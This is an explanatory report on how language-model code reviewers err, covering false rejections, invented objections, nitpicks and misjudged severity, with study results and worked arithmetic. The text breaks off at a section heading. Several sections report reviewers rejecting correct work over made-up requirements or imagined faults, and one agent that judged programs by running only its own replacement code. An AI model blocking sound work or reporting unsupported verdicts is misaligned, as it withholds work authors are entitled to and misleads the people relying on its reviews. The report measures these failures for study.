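# How language-model reviewers err: leniency, invented objections and misjudged severity

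## What a model reviewer does and how it can be wrong

In code review, someone other than the author checks a change to a program for mistakes before it goes in. The reviewer used to be a colleague, but is now often a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. Models also review scientific papers and check the output of other AI agents. Code review is the easiest of these to study, because running the program can often show whether the reviewer was right.

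Model reviewers err in four ways: they let faulty work through, object to sound work, distract authors with trivial points, and misjudge how serious a fault is. A change that reduces one of these errors can easily make another worse, so it helps to distinguish them from the start.

### Pull requests, diffs and findings

On GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code, an author proposes a change by opening a pull request, a proposal to merge code from one branch (a separate line of work on the same project) into another (GitHub, *About pull requests*). The pull request displays the diff, the set of lines that differ between the two branches. Reviewers can comment, approve the change or ask for further changes. Administrators can require an approval before anyone merges (GitHub, *Reviewing changes in pull requests*).

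A model reviewer receives the diff as text, sometimes with access to the rest of the project, and returns a review in a fixed form. In OpenAI's guide *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, the model must return a verdict, either "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", and a list of findings. Each finding describes one issue and has a title, an explanation, a file and line range, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a priority from 0 to 3.

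The priority is a severity rating, which is how serious the issue is. Some fields use "severity" to mean how harsh a reviewer is, but this report does not. Every vendor has its own scale. GitHub's Copilot labels comments High, Medium or Low. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation distinguishes Important findings, which the author should fix before merging, from minor ones, called Nits, and has a separate label for bugs that predate the change.

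The consequences of the verdict also vary. By default, Anthropic's tool neither approves nor blocks a pull request, and Copilot only leaves comments. But since September 2026 every Copilot review has also assessed whether the change is ready to approve, and administrators can authorize Copilot to approve it, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced. If they do, a wrong verdict can help put faulty code into the product.

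### One function, one bad review

Suppose an online shop needs a function that works out what a customer pays. Orders of 50 euros or more ship free. Smaller orders pay 5 euros for shipping, and an empty basket costs nothing. The author opens a pull request that adds this:

```python
def order_total(prices):
    if len(prices) == 0:
        return 0
    tmp = 0
    for price in prices:
        tmp = tmp + price
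    if tmp > 50:
        shipping = 0
    else:
        shipping = 5
    return tmp + shipping
```

The function works except for one bug. The comparison should be `tmp >= 50`, because an order of exactly 50 euros should ship free, but the function charges 55.

The reviewer returns the verdict "patch is incorrect" with two findings:

| Finding | Severity |
|---|---|
| Customers with an empty basket pay 5 euros for shipping. | Minor |
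| `tmp` is an unclear name for the running total. Rename it `subtotal`. | Critical |

This short review fails in four ways. It misses the real defect, which is in the comparison with 50. The empty-basket complaint is an invented issue, a finding that describes a fault the work does not have, since the function returns 0 for an empty basket before it reaches the shipping step. The remark about `tmp` is a nitpick, true but too minor to be worth the author's attention when customers are paying the wrong amount. Labeling that nitpick "critical" also misjudges its severity. Sample reviewer instructions in Anthropic's documentation rank naming suggestions as "Nit at most".

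Any of these can occur without the others. If the reviewer had marked the name as minor, the comment would still be a nitpick, but the severity would be right. If it had found the faulty comparison but called it trivial, it would have detected the bug but misjudged its severity, which can do as much harm as missing it. Codex posts only findings of the two highest priorities, P0 and P1, on GitHub, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. With a filter like that, the author never sees a real bug that the reviewer rated too low.

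Real reviews show the same gap between finding a fault and giving it the right weight. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), models reviewed patches that were plausible but wrong. Anthropic's Haiku model, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 of the wrong patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

Reviewers can invent much more elaborate issues than the empty basket. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security holes in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a claimed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some had explicit instructions to attack the claim. The claimed flaw was a padding oracle, which lets an attacker decrypt messages by watching how a program responds to malformed ones. A single practical test showed that it did not exist. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that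 models gave for rejecting correct programs and found more ordinary inventions. Some models added a requirement that nobody had stated. Others claimed, without evidence from the code, that the program would crash, or raised an edge case that it already handled, as in the shop example.

The verdict in the shop example is still right. The code is defective and the reviewer rejected it, so anyone who scores only verdicts would count this review as a success. Mahmud (2026) found reviews of this kind in *RTLReviewBench*, after asking twelve models to judge small hardware designs, called modules, and checking their stated reasons. Two models correctly flagged a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed legal syntax and never mentioned the reset.

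A correct verdict helps the author little if the reasons for it are wrong. In the shop example, the author would rename `tmp`, point out that empty baskets already cost nothing, and resubmit. The reviewer would then have no objections left and would probably approve, and the shop would still charge 55 euros for a 50-euro order.

Models make such errors even when they review work by another developer's model, although reviewing their own work and missing the same problems again may well make the errors worse. In Mahmud's study, models of the Qwen family wrote 97 of the 114 faulty modules. All twelve reviewers came from other developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta) and saw only the specification and the module. Every reviewer rejected some correct modules, and eleven of the twelve accepted at least one faulty module. The reviewers and the models that wrote the modules were not strictly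 independent, because they learned from much the same public text, but they had no developer, model or conversation in common. A team that assigns review to another company's model should therefore expect the same kinds of error.

### Naming and counting the errors

A reviewer makes a false rejection when it rejects correct work and a false acceptance when it approves defective work. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct submissions that the reviewer rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of defective submissions that it approves. The two rates have different denominators, so they need not add up to any fixed total.

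Many papers use "false positive" and "false negative" instead of these plain terms, which causes confusion because the papers disagree about which class is positive. Jin and Chen make correct code the positive class, so they call a correct program that the model rejects a false negative. Mahmud makes buggy code the positive class, so the same error is a false positive. A reader who compared the two papers' false negatives would be comparing rejected correct code with accepted buggy code. Vendors use "false positive" in a third way, to mean a single mistaken finding.

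The usual measures for findings are precision, the share of reported findings that are real, and recall, the share of real defects that the reviewer reports. The shop review has a recall of zero because it misses the only defect. Its precision is 50% because one of its two findings is true, but this makes the review look much better than it is, since the true finding is the nitpick. A reviewer could reach 100% precision by making only correct comments about variable names.

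Precision also depends on which findings the researchers count as real. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), for example, compared findings with a list of errors planted in documents and code-like artifacts. A finding that correctly identified a defect present before the planting counted against the reviewer.

### Stricter is not the same as better

A reviewer that starts rejecting more work will usually catch more defects, even if its judgment hasn't improved. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, gives a way to tell whether it has.

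The theory treats the reviewer as if it gave each submission a score for how suspicious it looks. Defective work tends to score higher than correct work, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects whatever scores above some threshold, which represents how sure it must be of a fault before it acts. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells good work from bad, whatever its threshold: the further apart the two groups of scores lie, the better the discrimination. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. If H is the share of defective work that the reviewer rejects and F is the share of correct work that it rejects, then

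d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The quantity d′ measures discrimination and c measures the position of the threshold. When the action in question is a rejection, a negative c marks a reviewer that is quick to reject.

Suppose a reviewer rejects 84% of defective work and 16% of correct work. The z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. If an instruction to be suspicious lowers its threshold by one standard deviation, it rejects about 98% of defective work and 50% of correct work. Its d′ is still 2, so it distinguishes good work from bad only as well as before. A test using only defective work would show an improvement from 84% to 98%, but on an even mix of good and bad work, overall accuracy drops from 84% to 74%.

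Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed a similar shift in *Beyond Accuracy*. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and the researchers varied how much detail each recommendation included about how it had already been checked. The models wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when given no such account and 60% when given a detailed one. They caught nearly every planted error in both conditions, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The estimate of d′ changed little (from 2.42 to 2.66), while c went from −0.94 to −1.59. The d′ values are rough, because a few judgments can change d′ considerably when a reviewer catches nearly every error, but the increase in wrong rejections does not depend on them.

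A stricter instruction does not improve a reviewer's discrimination. Trębacz and colleagues could move OpenAI's reviewer between reporting only the most certain, critical issues and reporting as much as possible, but this traded precision against recall. A newer model with access to the whole repository scored higher on both.

### Why the defect rate matters

How far a rejection can be trusted depends heavily on the defect rate, the share of submitted work that is defective, even if the reviewer's discrimination and threshold never change.

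The share of a reviewer's rejections that are right depends on how many submissions are defective. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports a false-acceptance rate of 1% and a false-rejection rate of 3.7%, obtained from six models on short programs after correcting the benchmark's labels. If 10 of 100 submissions are defective, a reviewer with these rates rejects, on average, 9.9 of the defective ones and 3.3 of the 90 correct ones, so about 75% of its rejections are right. If only 2 of the 100 are defective, it makes about 2.0 true rejections and 3.6 false ones, so only about 35% of its rejections are right.

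| Defective submissions per 100 | True rejections | False rejections | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.5 | 1.9 | 96% |
| 30 | 29.7 | 2.6 | 92% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 75% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 35% |

In general, with defect rate p, false-acceptance rate a and false-rejection rate r, the share of rejections that are right is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r]

This reviewer rejects 99% of defective work and 3.7% of correct work, so it is about 27 times as likely to reject a defective submission as a correct one. A rejection therefore multiplies the odds of a defect by about 27. If 10 in 100 submissions are defective, a rejection raises the odds from 1:9 to 27:9, or 3:1. If 2 in 100 are defective, it raises them from 1:49 to 27:49, or about 1:2. Half of all rejections are wrong when about 3.6% of submissions are defective.

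As authors get more careful and submit fewer defects, the reviewer's approvals become more trustworthy and its rejections less so. With 10 defective submissions per 100, about one approved submission in 870 is defective. With 2 per 100, it is fewer than one in 4,000. A developer who says the tool has become noisier may therefore be right even though nobody has changed it.

The same arithmetic applies to benchmark results. Mahmud's collection pairs every faulty module with a correct one, so its defect rate is 50%, and at that rate 96% of this reviewer's rejections would be right. The share will be far lower for a team whose authors test their code before asking for review. False-acceptance and false-rejection rates change less from one setting to another than precision does. But they stay the same only if the faults are equally easy to spot, and faults that have survived the author's own tests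 are probably harder to spot.

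## Experiments on matched correct and faulty programs

To measure how often a reviewer rejects correct programs and accepts faulty ones, researchers show it a correct program and a faulty one for each requirement, one at a time. The false-rejection and false-acceptance rates then cover the same requirements, so neither can be lower just because its requirements were easier.

Testing reviewers on only faulty or only correct programs can be misleading. In Mahmud's study of hardware reviewers, GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the faulty modules and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 96%, so GPT-4.1 looks slightly better on faulty modules alone. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 59% of the correct modules, while Haiku rejected 2%. GPT-4.1 judged both modules in a pair correctly 40% of the time, compared with 95% for Haiku.

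A test with only correct programs can't show whether a reviewer has also become more likely to accept faulty ones. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, ran such a test on three models. When they told GPT-4o to summarize what the program should do and what it actually does, and then compare the two, the share of correct programs it accepted on one benchmark rose from 52% to 85%. That increase could mean better judgment or just a greater readiness to approve.

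### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In their 2026 study, Jin and Chen added the faulty programs. They took over 700 tasks from three public collections of short Python functions: HumanEval, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) and QuixBugs. Faulty versions already existed for HumanEval and QuixBugs. For MBPP, the researchers joined part of a known faulty solution to the rest of the correct one. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B) then judged every program without running it, under three prompts:

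- **Verdict only.** Does the code meet the requirement, yes or no?
- **Verdict and explanation.** The same, plus a short reason.
- **Verdict, explanation and fix.** Yes or no; after a no, explain the fault with reference to particular lines and write a corrected program.

When also asked for an explanation and a fix, the models rejected more correct code. In Farrag's averages over the five models and three collections, false rejection rose from 41.9% with the verdict alone to 60.7% with the explanation and fix, while false acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. These averages give a d′ of about 1.4 before and 1.1 after. The estimates are rough because they pool very different models, but they show no sign that the longer prompt improved discrimination.

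The trade-off was particularly poor for GPT-4o on MBPP, where the longer prompt removed nearly all of its 19 false acceptances but raised its false rejections from 184 to 451, or about 14 extra false rejections for each false acceptance avoided. Other models' results changed less. Mistral's changed in the opposite direction on HumanEval, where it rejected slightly fewer correct programs and accepted twice as many faulty ones when it had to explain its verdicts.

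Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models from six vendors, the same prompts, and Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. After an audit of the labels, 1,036 programs remained, 424 correct and 612 faulty. False rejection rose from 10.6% with the verdict alone to 14.0% with an explanation and 16.0% with an explanation and fix. In paired comparisons of each reviewer's verdicts on the same program, the rise from the first prompt to the third was 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 6.7). Of 2,537 pairs on correct programs, 158 changed from approval to rejection and 22 from rejection to approval. False acceptance stayed near 1%, so stricter reviewing could catch few additional faulty programs.

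| Study and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation and fix | False acceptance, verdict only | False acceptance, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, five models | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Replication, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Replication, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Replication, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

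With the original scoring, the longer prompt multiplied false rejections by about 1.4 in both studies. The baseline rate differed between the studies, and it is hard to say why because the models, sampling settings and system prompt all changed together. Better models probably explain part of the difference. In an extension of the replication, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs under the longest prompt, while the smaller Claude Haiku rejected 18.6%.

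The last row of the table uses labels that Farrag corrected after checking disputed programs against their written requirements. That check and its follow-ups found 79 programs in the "correct" group that fail on valid inputs, so many reviewers had lost points for objecting to broken code. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, since the search concentrated on programs that some reviewer had rejected and could have missed defects in the others. Even with the corrected labels, the longer prompt added 2.2 points. Jin and Chen used the same programs, so their much higher rates probably include some justified rejections too.

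### How far reviewers differ

Individual reviewers varied widely around these averages. When Farrag's reviewers were asked for a verdict alone and scored against the audited labels, their false rejection rates ranged from 1.9% (GLM 5.3 Flash) to 24.8% (GPT-6 Luna). GPT-6 Luna's rate rose the least under the longer prompt, by 2.6 points, but it still rejected more correct programs than any other reviewer.

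Mahmud found an even wider range, from 2% to 59%, with code in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. A circuit simulator confirmed every label. The twelve reviewers together made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances on equal numbers of correct and faulty modules.

| Reviewer | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
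| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

Haiku and GPT-5.4 each accepted four faulty modules, but GPT-5.4 rejected 33 correct ones and Haiku only two. Haiku was better at telling correct modules from faulty ones (d′ is about 3.9 for Haiku and 2.4 for GPT-5.4), and no change of threshold would remove that difference.

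A model's false-rejection rate varies between tasks, though. Haiku rejected 1.8% of correct modules here and 10.8% of correct programs in Farrag's verdict-only test, which differed in language, prompt and label reliability. A team choosing a reviewer would do better to measure the rate on its own kind of code than to rely on a figure from either study.

Models do not lean toward rejection in every task. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models judged whether programs had certain properties, such as always finishing. They missed 1,069 violations and raised 148 false alarms, though how lopsided that is depends on how many of the properties held. The most common failure, in 44% of the misses, was not considering the input or path that triggers the violation. The tendency to reject too much appears when models check code against a written requirement,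 and it may not extend to other tasks.

### What the mistaken objections claim

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections into twelve categories. The shop function from the previous section can illustrate the main ones. Suppose its author has corrected it by changing `tmp > 50` to `tmp >= 50`. The objections below are made up, and all of them would be bad reasons to reject the corrected function.

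| Category | What the reviewer does | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | Claims that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | "The shipping step is flawed, so totals will be wrong." |
| Added requirement | Demands something the requirement does not mention | "The function must refuse negative prices." |
| Boundary error | Claims a mistake at a limit that the code handles correctly | "An order of exactly 50 euros still pays for shipping." |
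| Misread specification | Takes the requirement to mean something else | "Each item under 50 euros should pay its own shipping." |
| Overthought edge case | Worries about an extreme input the requirement does not cover | "The total is wrong if a price is infinite." |
| Assumed type | Expects a different kind of input | "Prices arrive as text, so the addition fails." |
| Imagined runtime fault | Predicts a crash without evidence | "An empty basket causes an index error." |
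| Performance complaint | Treats speed as a requirement | "The loop is slower than Python's built-in `sum`." |
| Style complaint | Rejects working code for how it reads | "`tmp` is an unclear name." |

The other three categories cover worries about rounding, explanations too vague to classify, and leftovers.

Logic errors accounted for 48.2% of the explanations for these rejections, added requirements for 14.1%, boundary errors for 13.2% and misread specifications for 11.7%. Complaints about style, speed and rounding were rare, so an instruction to ignore style would have prevented few of the rejections.

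The largest category, claimed logic errors, is also the least informative, because reviewers often gave no input on which the program would fail, leaving the author nothing to check. Some of these objections were presumably true, since some of the supposedly correct programs were defective. Farrag examined programs that reviewers had rejected and confirmed 39 more defective ones. In 29 of them, a reviewer had already named the actual defect.

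In the hardware study, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a working multiplier with 98% confidence, on the mistaken grounds that shifting a 4-bit number would cut off the upper bits. Verilog first widens the number to the 8 bits of its destination, so no bits are lost. Other reviewers faulted code for lacking a particular delay or style of reset that the specification never mentioned, or for using legal constructs from a newer version of the language. Mahmud counted 61 correct modules that GPT-4.1 mini rejected, 27 of them over bit widths, encodings and port limits, and 22 over timing, resets and waveforms.

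All twelve reviewers rejected one of the "correct" reference modules. They had read the specification properly, and the module did not follow it.

### Verdict first or reason first

Asking for an explanation makes verdicts worse, which is surprising because step-by-step reasoning often helps models elsewhere. The order of the answer may explain part of this. In the longest prompt, the model writes YES or NO before it explains anything, so unless it reasons privately first, the explanation comes too late to inform the verdict. The request can then influence the verdict only through its wording, and asking for a detailed objection and a repair after a NO may suggest that the program has a fault.

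Mahmud tested the order of verdict and reason on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B. The standard form put the verdict first, followed by a short reason. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the model to trace the circuit step by step, but leaving the verdict first, made the answers about three times as long and lowered accuracy by a point. Making both changes raised accuracy by 13 points.

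When the models had to give the verdict before the reason, some gave reasons that contradicted their verdicts. Gemma approved a module that should have computed XNOR (true when two inputs match), then worked through the logic, found that it computed XOR (true when they differ) and concluded that the module was buggy. The recorded verdict was still an approval. The twelve models produced 15 such contradictions, and all 15 verdicts were correct when the reason came first.

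The gain in accuracy has different causes in different models. Gemma's false rejections fell from 38.6% to 15.8% while its false acceptances stayed at 3.5%, so it got better at telling correct programs from faulty ones (d′ rose from about 2.1 to 2.8). GPT-4.1 mini's false rejections fell from 53.5% to 18.4%, but its false acceptances rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. Its d′ rose only from about 1.9 to 2.0, so it mostly became more lenient. This change raises accuracy on a test where half the programs are faulty, but a team worried about missed bugs might not want it.

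Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models and took the majority, but accuracy did not improve because all five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of modules. Filtering by confidence would not have helped Gemma either, because when it gave its verdict first, it reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules and was wrong on 48.

### What the fixes repair and what they break

The longer prompt appeals to developers because it returns an explanation and a fix. In one of Farrag's cases, Claude Haiku rejected a QuixBugs function meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its explanation showed that the call for 35 and 21 led to a call for 14 and 21, which would then repeat forever. The fix moved the remainder to the other argument, and the repaired function passed its tests.

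That was typical. When reviewers correctly rejected a faulty program, their fixes passed the task's tests in 93.1% of 3,643 reviews, and in 85.1% of those using the two strongest test suites. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect. Jin and Chen reported much lower agreement, between 38% and 75%, but they measured whether the explanation matched the benchmark's category of bug, such as "missing logic" or "value misuse". A reviewer can find the faulty line but misclassify the bug, and finding the line is more useful to someone repairing the program.

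Fixes to correct programs are more dangerous. Under the audited labels, Farrag's reviewers proposed 406 fixes to programs in the correct group. Of these, 50 failed the tests and 21 did not run, so 17.5% broke the program. Most of those that did not run had changed the function's name or return type. After adjudication removed the programs that turned out to need fixing, the share rose to 28.9%. Only 121 fixes were left, so the 95% interval is wide, from 14% to 44%.

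At the adjudicated rates, a team that applied every proposed fix without testing it would repair about 9.2 faulty programs and break about 1.5 correct ones if 10 of its 100 submissions were faulty. If only 2 were faulty, it would repair about 1.8 and break about 1.7. A team that already writes careful code would therefore break roughly as many programs as it repaired.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each draft and returned a final program without running any code. Hidden tests established which drafts were correct, so it is possible to count both the faulty drafts the reviewer fixed and the correct ones it broke, even though the drafts were not planted pairs of correct and faulty programs.

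| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Codex's review of Claude's drafts lowered the pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%. Only ten of the 116 drafts were faulty, so Codex had far more chances to break a correct program than to repair a faulty one. In one case it completely rewrote a working solution that used a sorted list, and the new version failed. The set-up probably contributed to the damage, since the reviewer had to output a full program every time and never decided separately whether the draft needed changing. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to make that decision first.

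### Showing the reviewer what the code does

Evidence that the code works did little to reduce false rejection. Farrag ran the examples printed in each requirement and gave the reviewer the results beside the expected values. Under the longest prompt, false rejection fell by only 1.5 points and stayed above the rate for a bare verdict with no evidence. With the adjudicated labels, it fell by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. For Claude Opus 5.5, false rejection under the audited labels rose by 2.4 points, although part of the rise could come from a change in how requests were sent to the model.

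A likely reason is that the examples do not address the objection. If a reviewer objects that a program mishandles huge integers, accented letters or repeated values, correct results on two ordinary inputs do not show whether the objection is right.

A reviewer that could run code still rejected some correct programs. Farrag had Codex, using GPT-6.2 Astra and allowed to run Python, review 300 HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18%. The six reviewers without tools rejected an average of about 9% of the correct HumanEval programs. Codex also used a different model from those reviewers, so the gap does not measure the effect of tools.

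According to its logs, the agent used commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of them, it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the program as submitted once. A passing fix does not show that the original program was broken. Telling the agent to reproduce the fault in the submitted program before proposing a repair seems an obvious thing to try, but this experiment did not test it.

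### What short programs cannot show

All of this evidence comes from small pieces of code. Mahmud's modules run from 6 to 134 lines, with a median of 22, and the Python and Java tasks are single functions. Each module or function comes with a written requirement meant to specify everything the code must do. A change in a real project may touch a dozen files, and some of its requirements may be found only in the surrounding code or known only to a colleague.

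Missing context causes errors even when the program is a single function. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined the wrong verdicts of eight models on Java and Python functions. In 32% of the wrong approvals, the model lacked the context to tell that the function needed a particular element of the project to work. In some wrong rejections, the model objected to elements missing from its input, although they belonged to Java's standard library.

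It is also unclear how the error rates grow with the size of a change. If a reviewer had a 3.7% chance of wrongly objecting to each function, and the chances were independent, it would reject 53% of correct changes containing 20 functions. The chances are surely not independent, and a reviewer might well skim a long change and raise fewer objections to each part. Tests on single functions cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They also cannot show whether a reviewer that finds one of five defects would find the other four, because each faulty program counts as caught after a single rejection.

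The low false-acceptance rates are the least trustworthy results. Most of the faulty programs in the Python and Java tests contain a planted bug, often a single altered operator or value. On 42 hardware designs with both kinds of bug, Mahmud's reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones that models had made while writing the code. False rejection hardly differed between the planted-bug and real-bug tests. Farrag's figure of about 1% therefore probably understates how often the same reviewers would approve real faulty code. False-rejection rates may also be too low on public benchmarks, because a model that saw the standard solution in training can more easily recognize it as correct.

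Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary development, using Python tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The average score did not change significantly, which could mean either that the reviews had no effect or that they did as much harm as good. When Claude reviewed its own contest solutions, the pass rate stayed the same because the review led to three programs being fixed and three others being broken.

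## Experiments that make the reviewer stricter or more sparing

A team can tell a reviewer to report less if it rejects too much correct work, or to look harder if it misses bugs. These instructions change how much the model reports, but mostly by moving its threshold for reporting an issue, so a team that asks for more defects also gets more invented ones.

### Longer critiques catch more and invent more

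OpenAI met this trade-off when it trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, describe each bug, and then compare several critiques of the altered code. The contractors rated whether a critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, and whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem. They also gave each critique an overall rating. OpenAI used these overall ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique, and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

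Critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented issue. In one sample, CriticGPT reviewed a function that should open files only inside a directory called `/safedir`. It correctly objected that the function checked only the start of the path, so a directory with a similar name would pass. It also complained that the function opened files for reading only, although nobody had asked for write access.

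The researchers wanted to control this trade-off without retraining the model, so they added a search called Force Sampling Beam Search. A critique consists of highlights, which are quoted passages of code, each followed by a comment. The search builds up critiques one highlight at a time:

1. Add the marker that opens a highlight, so that the model has to pick a passage to criticize, and sample four continuations.
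2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end of each surviving critique and open another highlight, so that the model has to add a comment. Sample four continuations of each.
4. Keep the best two again and repeat, for four rounds in all.
5. Out of the 28 critiques from all rounds (4 + 8 + 8 + 8), return the one with the highest total score.

The total score is

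reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

The length modifier is a bonus added to a critique's reward-model score for each highlight. For example, a short critique might have a score of 1.0 and two highlights, and a long one a score of 0.6 and four highlights. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.0, so the search returns the short critique. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.8, so it returns the long one. A long critique still needs a decent reward-model score to be chosen, which limits padding.

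McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers that produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights. The settings that produced more highlights gave more comprehensive critiques but also more spurious claims. They used the four-highlight setting by default but did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT.

Two other changes worked better than adjusting these settings. CriticGPT without the search had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, at least on bugs that people had found earlier. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques also combined thoroughness and accuracy better than the model could at any setting. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own.

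All the test programs had a known bug, so the experiment didn't test how CriticGPT handles correct code. The search would probably do badly on such code because it forces the model to criticize something, so about the best it could return is a nitpick.

### Moving along a curve or shifting it

For its later code reviewer, OpenAI controlled the same trade-off with the instructions described earlier, which ranged from sparing to exhaustive. Trębacz and colleagues plotted precision against recall for each instruction, producing a curve. Changing the instruction moves the reviewer along that curve, whereas a better reviewer has a different curve, with higher precision at the same recall.

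A reviewer whose recall rises while its precision falls may only have moved along the same precision-recall curve. If both rise on the same set of work, the curve has almost certainly shifted. Both rose when OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1-Codex and gave the new model access to the whole repository.

This comparison changed the model and its access together, but OpenAI also tested access alone. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the repository and run code. Training specifically for review improved the results further. More computation also helped, mostly by reducing false alarms. However, that test counted only issues that people had already confirmed, so a reviewer got no credit for finding a new one.

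Access to the surrounding code can help where an instruction can't. Suppose a change divides a total by the number of orders. A reviewer that sees only the diff can't know whether that number is ever zero. An instruction to be thorough makes it report a possible division by zero, and an instruction to be sparing makes it keep quiet, but either could be wrong. Reading the code that calls the function can settle the question.

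OpenAI shipped its reviewer at a setting that gives up some recall for precision. The better setting for a team depends on how much harm missed problems and false objections each cause.

### Why precision can hide the threshold

Different models can also have very different thresholds on the same reviewing task. In *SWE-Bench++*, Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) used language models to check tasks for a programming benchmark. Each task pairs a description of a problem with tests that a solution must pass. The models looked for unclear descriptions and for tests that did not match them, so they were judging exercises rather than code changes.

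Wang and colleagues published rates rather than counts, but all five rows fit a set of 216 problematic tasks and 26 sound ones:

| Reviewer | Problematic tasks flagged (recall) | Sound tasks flagged (false-positive rate) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 199 of 216 (0.921) | 16 of 26 (0.615) | 0.926 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 191 of 216 (0.884) | 11 of 26 (0.423) | 0.946 |
| GPT-5 | 80 of 216 (0.370) | 4 of 26 (0.154) | 0.952 |
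| Senior human annotator | 214 of 216 (0.991) | 8 of 26 (0.308) | 0.964 |
| Lead human annotator | 208 of 216 (0.963) | 8 of 26 (0.308) | 0.963 |

The table treats a problematic task as the positive class. Wang and colleagues don't say so explicitly, but they write that GPT-5 missed "many problematic instances", which fits only this reading. If "positive" meant a sound task, GPT-5 would be the strictest of the three models instead of the most lenient.

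Claude flagged most of the sound tasks and GPT-5 missed most of the problematic ones, yet both had a precision above 92% because 89% of the tasks were problematic. A reviewer that flagged every task would have had a precision of 89.3%. If only 10% of the tasks had been problematic, the same error rates would have given Claude a precision of about 14% and GPT-5 about 21%.

Wang and colleagues describe the models' precision as close to that of the human annotators, which is true but makes the models look better than they are. The senior annotator found more of the problematic tasks than Claude did and flagged half as many sound ones. Changing Claude's threshold could not produce both improvements. The three models' thresholds clearly differ (c is about 0.7 for GPT-5 and −0.9 for Claude). Their d′ values range from about 0.7 for GPT-5 to 1.4 for Gemini, but with only 26 sound tasks, this ranking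 could easily be due to chance.

### Telling the model to expect trouble

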